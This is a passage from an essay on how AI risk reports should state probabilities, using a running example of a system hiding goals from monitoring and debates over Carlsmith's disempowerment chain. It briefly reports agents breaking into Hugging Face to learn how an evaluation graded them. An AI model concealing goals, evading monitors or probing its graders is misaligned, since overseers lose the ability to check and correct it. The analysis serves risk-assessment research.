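Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose having different people make the two judgements. They take their model from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which sends insurers a detailed account of a hypothetical attack and asks what it would cost them. The 2024 version described a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time and the wind. The insurers did not have to say how likely the attack was, so their answers were purely conditional.

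For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate community of underwriters, who set insurance prices, would estimate the probability that the story would come true within a given period and the losses if it did. They would revise these estimates in response to real events. The agency would then publish the story with the components of the updated risk estimate and start on the next story.

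The mathematics comes from insurance. In its simplest form, the total loss up to time *t* is the sum of the losses from each event:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events so far, and each Z is the loss from one event. If events arrive at an average rate of λ a year, and the size of a loss does not depend on how often losses occur, the expected loss per year is λ times the average loss. With a rate of 0.02 a year and an average loss of $800 million, that is $16 million. The rate corresponds to the premise, and the average loss to what follows if the premise comes true. Carpenter and colleagues point out that even this basic model is unusable until someone can describe the losses from a single event, which requires some idea of what could go wrong. It is therefore worth studying what would follow from the premise while the rate is still unknown.

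Carpenter and colleagues' analysis of a more elaborate model favours keeping the storytellers independent of the underwriters. There is also a practical reason to separate them, since a person who has spent weeks making a catastrophe believable is badly placed to judge how probable it is. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain pessimism as well as complacency, because underwriters with a specific story in front of them can give it less weight if it is implausible. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) has since urged the US government to run the terrorism exercise for the most severe AI risks.

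An AI developer could borrow the proposal's division of labour. The researchers who plant hidden goals in a model and test whether monitoring finds them would grade the mechanism, and people with no stake in those experiments would grade the premise. The proposal itself doesn't divide the work exactly this way, since the underwriters estimate both the probability and the losses, and it ends in a summary figure.

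### The example, rewritten

Under the rules above, an assessor might replace the example sentence with two short paragraphs. The grades, like the numbers, are only illustrative.

> This system is unlikely to be pursuing hidden goals. Our central estimate is 2%, with a plausible range of 0.1% to 20%. We have low confidence in this estimate because there is little direct evidence and experts disagree about how to read it. If the system does pursue hidden goals, current monitoring will probably fail to catch it before serious harm. We put the chance of failure at 80%. We have medium confidence in this estimate, which comes mainly from tests on goals that researchers planted.

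The wording keeps likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, as the intelligence directive requires. It gives the chances of both success and failure, as Mastrandrea and colleagues advise, because people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving. The second grade is medium because goals that arise on their own may be harder or easier to detect than planted ones.

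Supporters of a single total think that separate reporting defeats its own purpose, because a reader in a hurry will still want to know how worried to be and will combine the two paragraphs without help. One reader may average 2% and 80% to get 41%, when the correct product is 1.6%. Another may remember only the 80%. Using words instead of numbers makes the problem worse, because if "unlikely" means anything up to 33% and "likely" means anything from 66% upwards, their product could be anywhere from zero to 33%. The assessor can multiply correctly, so it seems perverse to leave the task to readers who may get it wrong.

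Those who prefer separate reporting reply that no single total is correct for every reader, because readers have different evidence about the premise. A regulator who has seen several companies' private incident reports may put H at 5%. She can multiply that by the report's 80% to get 4%, which she couldn't do if the report gave only the 1.6% total. Cotra (2026), who works on outside investigations at METR, makes a related argument about risk reports in general in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She wants evaluators to publish enough of their evidence for other scientists to form their own views, instead of having to trust the evaluator's judgement on hard questions. Supporters add that some decisions don't need a total. For example, an engineer improving the monitor needs to know where it fails given hidden goals.

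The reply works for the regulator and the engineer, but it is much less useful to a minister or journalist who has no independent view of H and will either use the assessor's 2% or guess. The obvious remedy is to add a third sentence: "Together, these estimates imply a 1.6% chance that the system pursues hidden goals and monitoring fails, or between 0.08% and 16% across the plausible range for the premise." The IPCC's rule does not forbid this, as long as the two judgements keep their own grades and the total is not given the better one.

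## The case against long chains of premises

Some critics think that long chains of premises lead people to give the premises probabilities that are too low. The running example has two links, H and F. Carlsmith's argument has six, and an assessor who wanted to justify the 2% for H might split H into five or six steps. Each extra step multiplies the overall probability by a number below one. If people set that number a little too low every time, the overall probability can end up far too low even though no single figure looks unreasonable.

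The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this mistake in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example is a forecast that Nate Silver, an election forecaster, made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which implied an overall chance of about 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had got through four of them. At 50% each, the two remaining stages implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, put it at 74%.

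Trump won, and Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. One upset proves little, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky grants that a low figure might have been reasonable in August. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, because it suggests that Silver's figures for the last two stages were wrong even assuming Trump would survive the first four. Yudkowsky thinks people who reason in stages tend to make three errors: they condition too little on the earlier stages, overlook other routes to the outcome, and give middling numbers.

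### Conditioning too little

A jar holds a hundred jelly beans, all the same colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance that all hundred are blue is one in three. Multiplying together a one-in-three chance for each bean gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which is absurd. If the first bean is blue, the rest must be too, so every factor after the first should be 100%.

An election campaign is a milder case of the same thing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a candidate is much stronger than he looks and would pass each of six stages 95% of the time. Otherwise he would pass each stage 45% of the time. His chance at the first stage is then 50%. But each success makes it more likely that he is stronger than he looks, so his chances at the later stages, given that he has passed all the earlier ones, rise to 55%, 62%, 71%, 79% and 86%. His chance of passing all six is the product,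 8.1%, about five times Silver's figure. After four successes, his chance of passing the last two stages is 68%, not far from the 74% in the markets. These numbers are invented, but they show how a forecaster could be right about the first stage and badly wrong about the chance of passing all six.

Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the later stages using his August opinion of Trump instead of the opinion he would hold after watching Trump win until March. Knowing the rule doesn't fully protect people from this error. We change our minds much less when we only suppose that something surprising has happened than when it actually happens.

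### Other routes to the same outcome

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises in a chain underestimates the probability of an outcome that can also come about in another way, as Carlsmith accepted for his own total.

For example, an assessor might split H into two steps: early training gives the system a goal that its developers didn't intend (20%), and the system still has that goal, and hides it, after later training (10%). The product is 2%. But later training might also create a new hidden goal. If there is a 1% chance of this in the cases that the first path doesn't cover, the probability of H rises to almost 3%. Yudkowsky doesn't think that missed paths made Silver's forecast much less accurate, though he says he has often seen them in other chains.

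### Middling numbers

People are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, because they sound overconfident. If each of six premises has a true probability of 90%, given that the earlier ones hold, the probability that all six hold is 53%. A cautious person who says 80% for each premise gets 26%, about half the correct figure, even though each estimate is only ten percentage points too low.

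The effect grows with the number of stages. If a claim that is really 90% probable is written as a chain of 24 conditions, the conditions need an average probability of about 99.6% each. Few people would say 99.6% about anything controversial. If they said 95% for each, which already sounds bold, the total would be 29%. So a sceptic who wants a low total can get one by adding stages and letting readers supply the probabilities. Yudkowsky points out that the markets' 74% for Trump's last two stages implied something like 90% for one and 80% for the other, which would have sounded rash from anyone without a market price to cite.

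Middling estimates for each step make the final estimate too low only when the true probabilities are high. If three steps each have a 10% chance, their combined probability is 0.1%, but someone who estimates each at 30% gets 2.7%, which is 27 times too high. Knowing whether a chain's estimate is too high or too low requires some idea of how likely its steps are, which is usually what people disagree about.

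### Whether catastrophe or survival is the chain

Nate Soares applies the objection to Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, the probability they give each one will drift towards 50%, and the combined probability of *n* steps will be near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. This gives 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

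His own estimate was also lower with the longer chain. For Carlsmith's three-step version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-step version he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%, eight percentage points lower, even though he was on guard against this effect. These are one person's quick guesses, so they are weak evidence, and Carlsmith's own total hardly changed when he did the same exercise.

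Soares's deeper complaint is about which outcome gets to be the chain. In Carlsmith's argument, six things must all go wrong for a catastrophe, and humanity survives if any one of them doesn't. Soares thinks that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. To show how this would feel, he wrote a chain for survival until 2070:

- there are at least 20 years to prepare: 50%
- making AI systems safe turns out to be fairly easy: 75%
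- the researchers who build them take the problem seriously and handle it competently: 60%

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe, about fifteen times Carlsmith's estimate. Soares stresses that these aren't his real numbers, but what a person trying to be modest might say. Carlsmith had also offered a "positively framed" version of his argument, but Soares didn't count it as a check because survival still needed only one thing to go right. He wants people to write one chain for catastrophe and another for survival, then reconcile them.

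Carlsmith replied that the survival chain tacitly assumes that humanity needs all three things. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with a mediocre research culture if the problem is easy. This is the error of missed routes again, this time in an estimate of the chance of survival. If humanity would survive in half of the cases where at least one condition fails, its chance of survival is 22.5% + 38.75%, or about 61%.

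The forecaster Eli Lifland, whose six answers multiplied to 30%, made a related complaint in his own review. He thinks the report frames the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when people should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. He compares this to a strategy board game, where good players aim for "win conditions", positions from which they can be fairly sure of winning. The framing matters because many people might build dangerous systems. A reader of Carlsmith's premises tends to picture one system, or one set of systems, and ask whether it would disempower humanity. Lasting safety requires that no developer anywhere deploy such a system, which is much harder to achieve.

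The running example has the same limit, since H is about "this system". If thirty systems each had a 1.6% chance of pursuing hidden goals that monitoring failed to catch, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one such failure would be 38%. Systems from one developer share much of their training, so their chances are not independent and the probability would be lower. Still, a reader who sees only the 1.6% may not consider how many systems there are.

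Carlsmith agreed that his report could have said more about the need for a state in which nobody deploys such systems. But he thought "win states" in general were too broad a subject, because they include questions about the misuse of well-behaved AI, mediocre outcomes, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that covering win states would make the project harder, but answered that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable enough to prevent them.

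### In defence of multiplying

The multiplication rule behind the chains is a theorem. If the conditional probabilities are right, their product is the right probability for the whole conjunction, however many steps there are. A multiplied estimate can go wrong only if an input probability is wrong or the conjunction differs from the outcome of interest. Several readers of Yudkowsky's post disliked the word "fallacy" for this reason. The name makes it easy to dismiss an argument for having stages, without showing that any of its figures are wrong.

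Yudkowsky called Jeff Kaufman's analysis of cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had conditioned each step on the earlier ones, and had said so in a footnote. For instance, he had estimated the chance that the cryonics company would go out of business given that society had not collapsed. He had left out other routes to revival because he thought them negligible, and put physical revival, as opposed to scanning the brain and running it on a computer, at under 0.1%. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided beforehand how high the probability must be for him to sign up, so he was not looking for a low number.

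Kaufman conceded that his first version had contained so many categories of "other" failure that together they came to 75%, which he corrected in a later version. He also agreed that it is really hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A reader of Yudkowsky's post gave an example from Kaufman's figures, which implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make revival more probable too. It would be hard for anyone to trace such effects through some thirty separate probabilities.

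Kaufman also defended the method in general, saying that two failures are too few to be a track record. He said businesses use it all the time to predict what share of a website's visitors will buy something. They estimate the share who get through each step and multiply, which he says works much better than guessing the final share directly. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting contest, recalled in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post that the contest's top forecasters used the method constantly.

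The sales example is less helpful for a premise like H than it looks. A shop has thousands of cases and can count how many of the people who reached the payment page went on to pay, so it can measure the conditional rate directly instead of imagining that the condition holds. No one knows how many systems have acquired an unintended goal in training, let alone what share of them went on to hide it.

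Carlsmith argues in defence that some claims really are conjunctions. His example is a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Refusing to split that up would be a mistake. He had already warned in his report that a direct forecast can hide how many things must happen. In his replies to Soares, he adds that the skill lies in working out how conjunctive a claim is and making explicit whatever links its steps. If Trump's chances of winning depended mainly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, that should be a separate premise, with some allowance for his winning without it. Carlsmith regards three steps as close to the minimum for the AI argument: advanced AI arrives, making it safe is a real problem, and people fail to solve it.

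He partly conceded the point and was considering raising his figure for premise 5, permanent disempowerment, because if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, it may be able to do much worse. He saw less connection between, for example, how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe, but he accepted that our evidence about the two can be linked even if the facts are unrelated. If the first few steps go as the pessimists predicted, that is a reason to trust the pessimists about the rest.

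The opposite fallacy can occur with a disjunctive risk, which comes about if any one of several routes occurs. Small overestimates for each route then add up to a total that is too high. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a total of 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If someone puts each at 20%, the total is 49%. A person who wants a high number can keep adding routes, just as a sceptic can keep adding stages. The disjunctive version may be harder to notice, because people often say only that "the case is disjunctive" and let the listener infer a high risk, without giving figures to check.

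The chance of each route should also be conditional on the others not having occurred. If the three 10% routes all depend on one underlying cause, so that they occur together or not at all, the chance that at least one occurs is 10% rather than 27%.

### Five ways out

In 2026 the argument came up again over a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, disagreed. The blogger, who writes under that name, listed five things that could prevent the disaster and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed:

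| What might prevent disaster | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training gives them acceptable goals | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers find better methods in time | 70% | 30% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the technology down | 60% | 40% |
| Superintelligence turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

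The numbers in the last column multiply to 2.6%. He considers himself an optimist compared with people who have studied the subject, but still finds a one-in-forty risk appalling.

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He argued that Trump's early victories made his later ones very likely, whereas even a world with misaligned AI and no near miss might escape disaster. He also noted that someone who had no idea and said 50% at each of the five steps would get 3.1%. He offered this in support of a low estimate, but it can equally count against him, since the number of steps alone would have brought a person with no information close to his answer.

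Max Harms, a researcher at the institute where Soares works, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that saying "given the earlier steps" doesn't guarantee that someone has really imagined them. His best evidence is that several of the blogger's reasons for optimism about better methods, such as shaping a system's drives through training, must already have failed at the previous step. Harms would merge the two steps into one with a 91% chance of success. Merging them doesn't change the total by itself, since the chance of failure is 30% × 30% = 9% either way. But it gives readers a reason to reconsider the 91%, which is a bold figure for an unsolved problem. Someone who, when asked directly, gives a 70% chance that some method will work in time should put the total risk at 8.6%, more than three times the blogger's figure.

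Harms disputes the 60% for a shutdown by listing five things it requires: the AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and keep the technology banned more or less permanently. At 80% each, these come to 33%, which would raise the total to 4.4%. Harms criticizes long chains, so it is odd that he uses one here. People who had noticed the danger and united against it would surely have a better chance of enforcing a ban than people picked at random. His argument does show that a single step can contain as many unstated conditions as a long chain lists, which was Carlsmith's point.

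He also shows that a careless chain of premises can make the risk look high as easily as low. Suppose someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels about right for a year they know nothing about. The chance of disaster within the century is then 63%.

Harms would use only two stages. People might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a near miss, and if they do build it, things might still turn out well. He gives no total, but says that anyone who puts the risk below 5%, given that somebody builds superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed. The blogger's figures imply 2.9% on that condition. That figure is low largely because it includes the chance of a shutdown, which Harms counts in the book's favour because it would mean that people had seen the danger and stopped. Without that chance, the blogger's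 other figures give 30% × 30% × 80%, or 7.2%, once superintelligence exists. The two men therefore disagree partly about which conditional probability they are discussing.

Readers of the exchange found two more misunderstandings. One pointed out that the blogger had probably used "RLHF", a training method based on human ratings, as shorthand for current methods in general, and Harms admitted that he had read the term too narrowly. Others objected when Harms described 2.6% as extreme confidence that things will be fine. They took "confidence" to mean how sure someone is of an estimate, and the blogger had said he was very unsure of his.

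### Fewer steps and a direct estimate

For a risk report, the objection is a reason to use fewer steps. A split is useful when different evidence bears on each side of it, or when different people are competent to judge each side. The split between H and F passes this test, since experiments with planted goals bear only on F given H. There is no data on any of the five steps that H could be split into, so that split fails the test. An assessor who gives each of the five steps 46% gets 2% for H. At 60% each, H comes to 7.8%, and the joint probability with F rises from 1.6% to 6.2%. No existing evidence could settle whether 46% or 60% is right for steps like these, so the 2% would depend more on the number of steps than on anything known about the system.

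An assessor can easily check an existing chain by merging steps. If the figures are consistent, a fresh estimate for two neighbouring steps taken together should equal the product of the separate estimates. If it doesn't, at least one of the figures needs another look. Soares's remedy, a second chain for the good outcome, also tests whether the figures are consistent.

The assessor can also estimate the premise directly, before working through any steps, and print that figure beside the product. The direct figure isn't automatically the better one, for the reason that Carlsmith gave. Averaging the two would hide the disagreement, so it is better to print both and explain the gap. How far chains mislead people in practice is a matter for experiments, but a reader can use a note like this one (again with invented figures) whatever those experiments find:

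> Our assessors put the chance that this system pursues hidden goals at 2% when they estimated it step by step, and at 5% before they saw the steps. They attribute most of the difference to ways hidden goals could arise that our steps leave out. If monitoring would fail to catch such a system 80% of the time, the chance that the system has hidden goals and monitoring misses it is 1.6% on the first estimate and 4% on the second.

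## The case against leading with remote premises

Some critics object to how prominently a report places a conditional claim. If a report opens with "If this system pursues hidden goals, current monitoring will fail to catch it", readers start worrying about monitoring before they have any reason to believe the system has hidden goals. Multiplying through, grading the parts separately and using fewer steps don't address this objection, because they only affect which figures are printed beside the sentence.

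The objection comes from a dispute about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. In the early 2000s, ethicists were debating whether people would have a right to immortality and what would happen to privacy once machines could read minds. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) complained that they had stopped asking whether any of this was likely. He called the habit the "if and then" syndrome. A sentence introduces a technology that looks improbable and merely possible, then makes it look inevitable by moving on to a consequence that demands attention now. He named this shift "foreshortening the conditional".

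Nordmann's examples already included machine agency. The argument was that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, we must change our criminal codes to hold machines responsible. Nordmann attributed this proposal to the futurologist Ian Pearson and many others.

His most developed example is life extension. He says it is "true and perfectly legitimate" that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounts to murder. But the "if" is then dropped, and anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality in a relevant period of time is accused of complicity in murder.

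The running example can lose its premise in the same way. "If this system pursued hidden goals, releasing it under current monitoring would be reckless" is a fair claim, but it can be shortened to "Releasing this system under current monitoring is reckless", which omits a premise with a probability of 2%.

### Nordmann's three arguments

Nordmann first argues that the step from "if" to "then" is a sleight of hand. He quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. According to the minutes, similar progress might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replies that no existing trend leads from controlling a device by concentration to transmitting thoughts, so there is nothing to extrapolate.

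Nordmann makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption, so it was important to consider intelligent machines arriving within 50 years. Nordmann objects that being unable to rule something out is a poor reason to take it seriously. He is right about the logic, but a premise can be true even if the argument for it is bad, and less than halfway through those 50 years, few people would still call Bostrom's premise incredible.

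He next argues that ethical concern is scarce. Nordmann and Rip develop this argument in *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), replying to the editors of a book on nanoethics. The editors had defended studying remote scenarios by arguing that being unprepared would be worse than raising irrelevant concerns. Nordmann and Rip answer that studying remote scenarios also takes attention away from present issues. While ethicists discussed implants that might read thoughts, they mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter their moods and even personalities.

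A risk report has limited space too, and pages about hidden goals leave less room for misuse and ordinary mistakes. But the strength of this argument depends on the probability of H, which nobody knows. With the illustrative figures used earlier, hidden goals account for most of the total risk if that probability is 2%, but only a small part if it is 0.1%.

Nordmann also argues that questions about enhanced humans are unintelligible. He says we can't imagine being something other than what we are, so we can't judge whether a new kind of human would be better. In his view, we can only treat a person as a bundle of functions and ask for more of each. This argument hardly applies to the running example, because we can understand what it means for monitoring to miss something without imagining being a different creature.

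### The flooded Netherlands

Nordmann does not reject every conditional about the future. In a footnote he considers the claim that if current warming trends continue, the sea will submerge the Netherlands within a few decades. People responded by asking whether they had reason to believe the trends would continue and, if so, whether anything could stop them, rather than by working out an ethics for life under water. These questions are about the present and the past, where there is evidence. He adds that foreshortening partly means skipping them, even though only present conditions determine whether the "if" can come true.

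For the running example, the equivalent questions are whether anything in the system's training or behaviour suggests hidden goals, and whether the developer could change the training to make them less likely. A report that followed this pattern would start with what investigators have looked for and found in deployed models and staged tests, and how hard anyone has looked at this particular system. The sentence about monitoring would come after that, to explain why the answer matters.

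This demand concerns the order of presentation and the evidence, so an assessor can meet it without deciding whether 2% is the right number. It assumes that readers give too little weight to the "if" in a conditional claim, which experiments would have to test.

### Looking before ignoring

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. As King, Whitaker and Jones reconstruct her argument in *Speculative Ethics*, some speculative possibilities would be very harmful or very good. We ought to identify these so that we can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the good ones, and that requires ethical analysis. If ethicists refused to consider anything speculative, they could only respond to problems that had already arisen. Roache accepts that some possibilities are too unlikely to deserve the effort, but thinks a severe outcome can deserve preparation even when it is improbable.

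One of Roache's examples is a child trapped in a cave. A search team will very probably not find the child alive, yet most people would be horrified if the team stayed home for that reason. King and colleagues change the case to several caves, each with one child, and too few rescuers. It then seems reasonable to start where the chance of success is greatest. This is a good point about scarcity, but it depends on the stakes being equal. If one cave holds a single child with a 60% chance of rescue and another holds twenty children with a 5% chance of rescuing them all, the first rescue saves 0.6 children on average and the second saves one. Roache's claim was about outcomes of unequal severity, so the changed case does not refute it.

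Roache's other examples are weaker. She mentions a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, in case it created a black hole that destroyed the Earth. King and colleagues answer that the lawsuit shows that the plaintiffs took the danger seriously, but not that they were right to. If any chance above zero of an immense catastrophe justified a ban, we would have to ban chemistry, since some new compound might destroy the ozone layer. Roache also cites bacteria that resist every antibiotic as a future problem worth preparing for. King and colleagues point out that resistant bacteria were already killing people, so an ethicist who cared only about current problems would have worked on them anyway.

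They take a position between Roache's and Nordmann's. They accept that speculative possibilities have a legitimate place, but think ethicists should weigh them against present problems by the size and likelihood of the harm or good at stake. For a risk report, this is a reason to examine the hidden-goals premise, since nobody can tell whether it is negligible without looking, but not a reason to put it on the first page. Roache's argument is about what deserves investigation, and an assessor can investigate a premise thoroughly and still give it only one paragraph.

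### Testing plausibility

Nordmann and Rip wanted "reality checks" on promises about new technologies. In *Assessing Expectations*, Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011) agree that ethicists shouldn't take such promises on trust, but think that a simple reality check is impossible because nobody can yet tell whether a claim about the future is true. They propose testing how plausible such claims are instead.

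Lucivero and colleagues start by splitting an expectation into claims about feasibility, usability and desirability, each of which needs its own kind of scrutiny. In one of their cases, the developers of a chip for testing male fertility at home claimed that it would count sperm reliably, that men would use it at home and get the results from a gynaecologist, and that it would meet a real need by making testing less awkward and cheaper. Lucivero and colleagues would also ask who is speaking, to whom, and what the speaker stands to gain. They recommend going to laboratories and scientific journals, where researchers have to convince their peers, instead of relying on press releases.

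An assessor could treat H in the same way, asking whether this kind of training can produce a goal that the system keeps and conceals, and whether the system would get a chance to act on that goal in normal customer use. The assessor could also ask who is making the claims about H, since a developer with a product to sell has a reason to play H down, while a researcher seeking a grant to study hidden goals has a reason to play it up.

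The method is weak because Lucivero and colleagues call a claim plausible when a particular audience finds it credible, and even expert audiences are often wrong. King and colleagues give examples of experts being too pessimistic and too optimistic. In 1984 biologists published the view that cloning mammals was impossible, and twelve years later Dolly the sheep was born. In 1999 Francis Collins, who directed the US genome institute, imagined doctors in 2010 prescribing preventive drugs based on a patient's genetic tests, but by 2010 little of this had happened. A plausibility test can expose an unsupported premise, but it can't distinguish a premise with a 0.1% chance of being true from one with a 20% chance.

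Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, reviews this debate and concludes that thinking about the future is still necessary despite Nordmann's criticisms. Urueña takes the criticisms as a reason to do it openly, with many people debating which futures are plausible and desirable.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on AI probabilities

The best-known version of the objection in AI policy is about probability estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

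Insurers can predict car accidents because they have records of similar drivers, but there are no past events similar to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts, which nobody has seen, because they have counted thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls with size. There is no such theory for AI risk, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasting experts. Participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

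A good track record wouldn't help, they say, because scoring rules barely penalize people who overestimate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that it reports a floor, ε, of 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, their average scores differ by only about ε², which is tiny compared with the random variation in each score. The number of forecasts needed to tell them apart therefore grows as 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million for a 1% floor. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it grows as 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

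They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "empirically undetectable", which is too strong. The numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on the long shots, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough to detect the exaggeration. Larger exaggerations are much easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if the 1% figures were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. However, this test needs hundreds of events, so it can't be used on forecasts of extinction.

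The argument is weaker against H than against extinction. Developers train many systems, and auditors can examine each of them, so they could eventually build a record of how often hidden goals arise. No such record exists yet, so the 2% in the example is the kind of number that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. But they object only to using such numbers in public policy, and allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their objection would therefore apply to a regulator that relied on the 2%, but not to a developer that used it internally.

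Kapoor and Narayanan have since moved from probabilities to the policies that might rest on them. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2026, lists three marks of an extraordinary measure: it restricts activity because of harms that are only anticipated, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for them, and it bypasses normal democratic processes. They don't rule out precaution, but say that the more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They prefer investing in resilience, meaning defences spread across society.

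Events have also made the premise less remote. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published in September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) set out what they call a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. In the most prominent of the incidents, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Trying to find out one's grade is different from having a lasting hidden goal, but in 2007 machine agency of this sort was only hypothetical.

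### Uncertainty in both directions

The best answer to the 2024 essay came from a reader in the comments. The reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if nobody can forecast the risk, since that claim is also a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

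The answer is strong because the developer has to decide whether to release the system even if nobody writes down a probability. A developer who releases it has in effect treated H as improbable enough, and leaving the 2% out of the report only makes that judgement harder to see. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* similarly criticises the pair's later work, rejecting the practice of setting apart a class of speculative risks and then giving them low priority.

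Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a footnote that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict freedom, so they don't feel obliged to examine underestimates as closely as overestimates. This is reasonable when a government proposes a ban, but less so for a developer's own risk report, because the developer wants permission, or at least acceptance, for something that could harm other people. In that case, the burden falls at least as heavily on whoever says the premise is remote.

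*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. This tracking works for milestones such as test scores, which Narayanan and Kapoor are also willing to forecast. It is much less useful for H, because we may never learn whether H is true.

### Drop it, move it or put the evidence first

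None of these authors discusses the running example, but their arguments imply different ways of handling it. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably drop the 2% from anything meant to guide policy but keep a clear account of the evidence. They could still support better monitoring, since it would also catch misuse and mistakes, even if no system ever has hidden goals.

Nordmann would want the evidence for the premise first. If there were none worth printing, he would move the conditional claim out of the assessment. He has nothing against improbable scenarios in philosophy, where people learn from Descartes's deceiving demon without believing in it. Lucivero and colleagues report that the philosopher Armin Grunwald draws a similar line between exploratory philosophy and applied ethics, and accuses Nordmann and Rip of confusing the two. Roache, King and colleagues, and Lucivero and colleagues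 would all keep the claim in the assessment, though King's and Lucivero's groups would want a reason for including it.

Putting the evidence first is the best of these options for H. Dropping the sentence would deprive engineers of a well-supported finding about their monitor. Moving it to an appendix is safer, but a premise can become less remote after the report comes out, and few people reread appendices. An assessor who moves it should therefore state in the main text what would justify moving it back, such as an audit that finds a concealed goal nobody planted.

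## Whether breaking a risk into steps biases the estimate

If Yudkowsky is right about multiple stages, people who work through a chain of premises should arrive at a lower probability than they would if asked for it directly. Forecasters have collected some relevant data, and psychologists have studied related errors for half a century. Both suggest that the format of a question affects estimates a good deal, but some common formats raise them.

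### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them with expertise in AI, reviewed Carlsmith's report for the forecasting company Good Judgment. They worked alone at first, then questioned one another on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. Everyone could make a final forecast in May 2023.

| Premise, given the earlier ones | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
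|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
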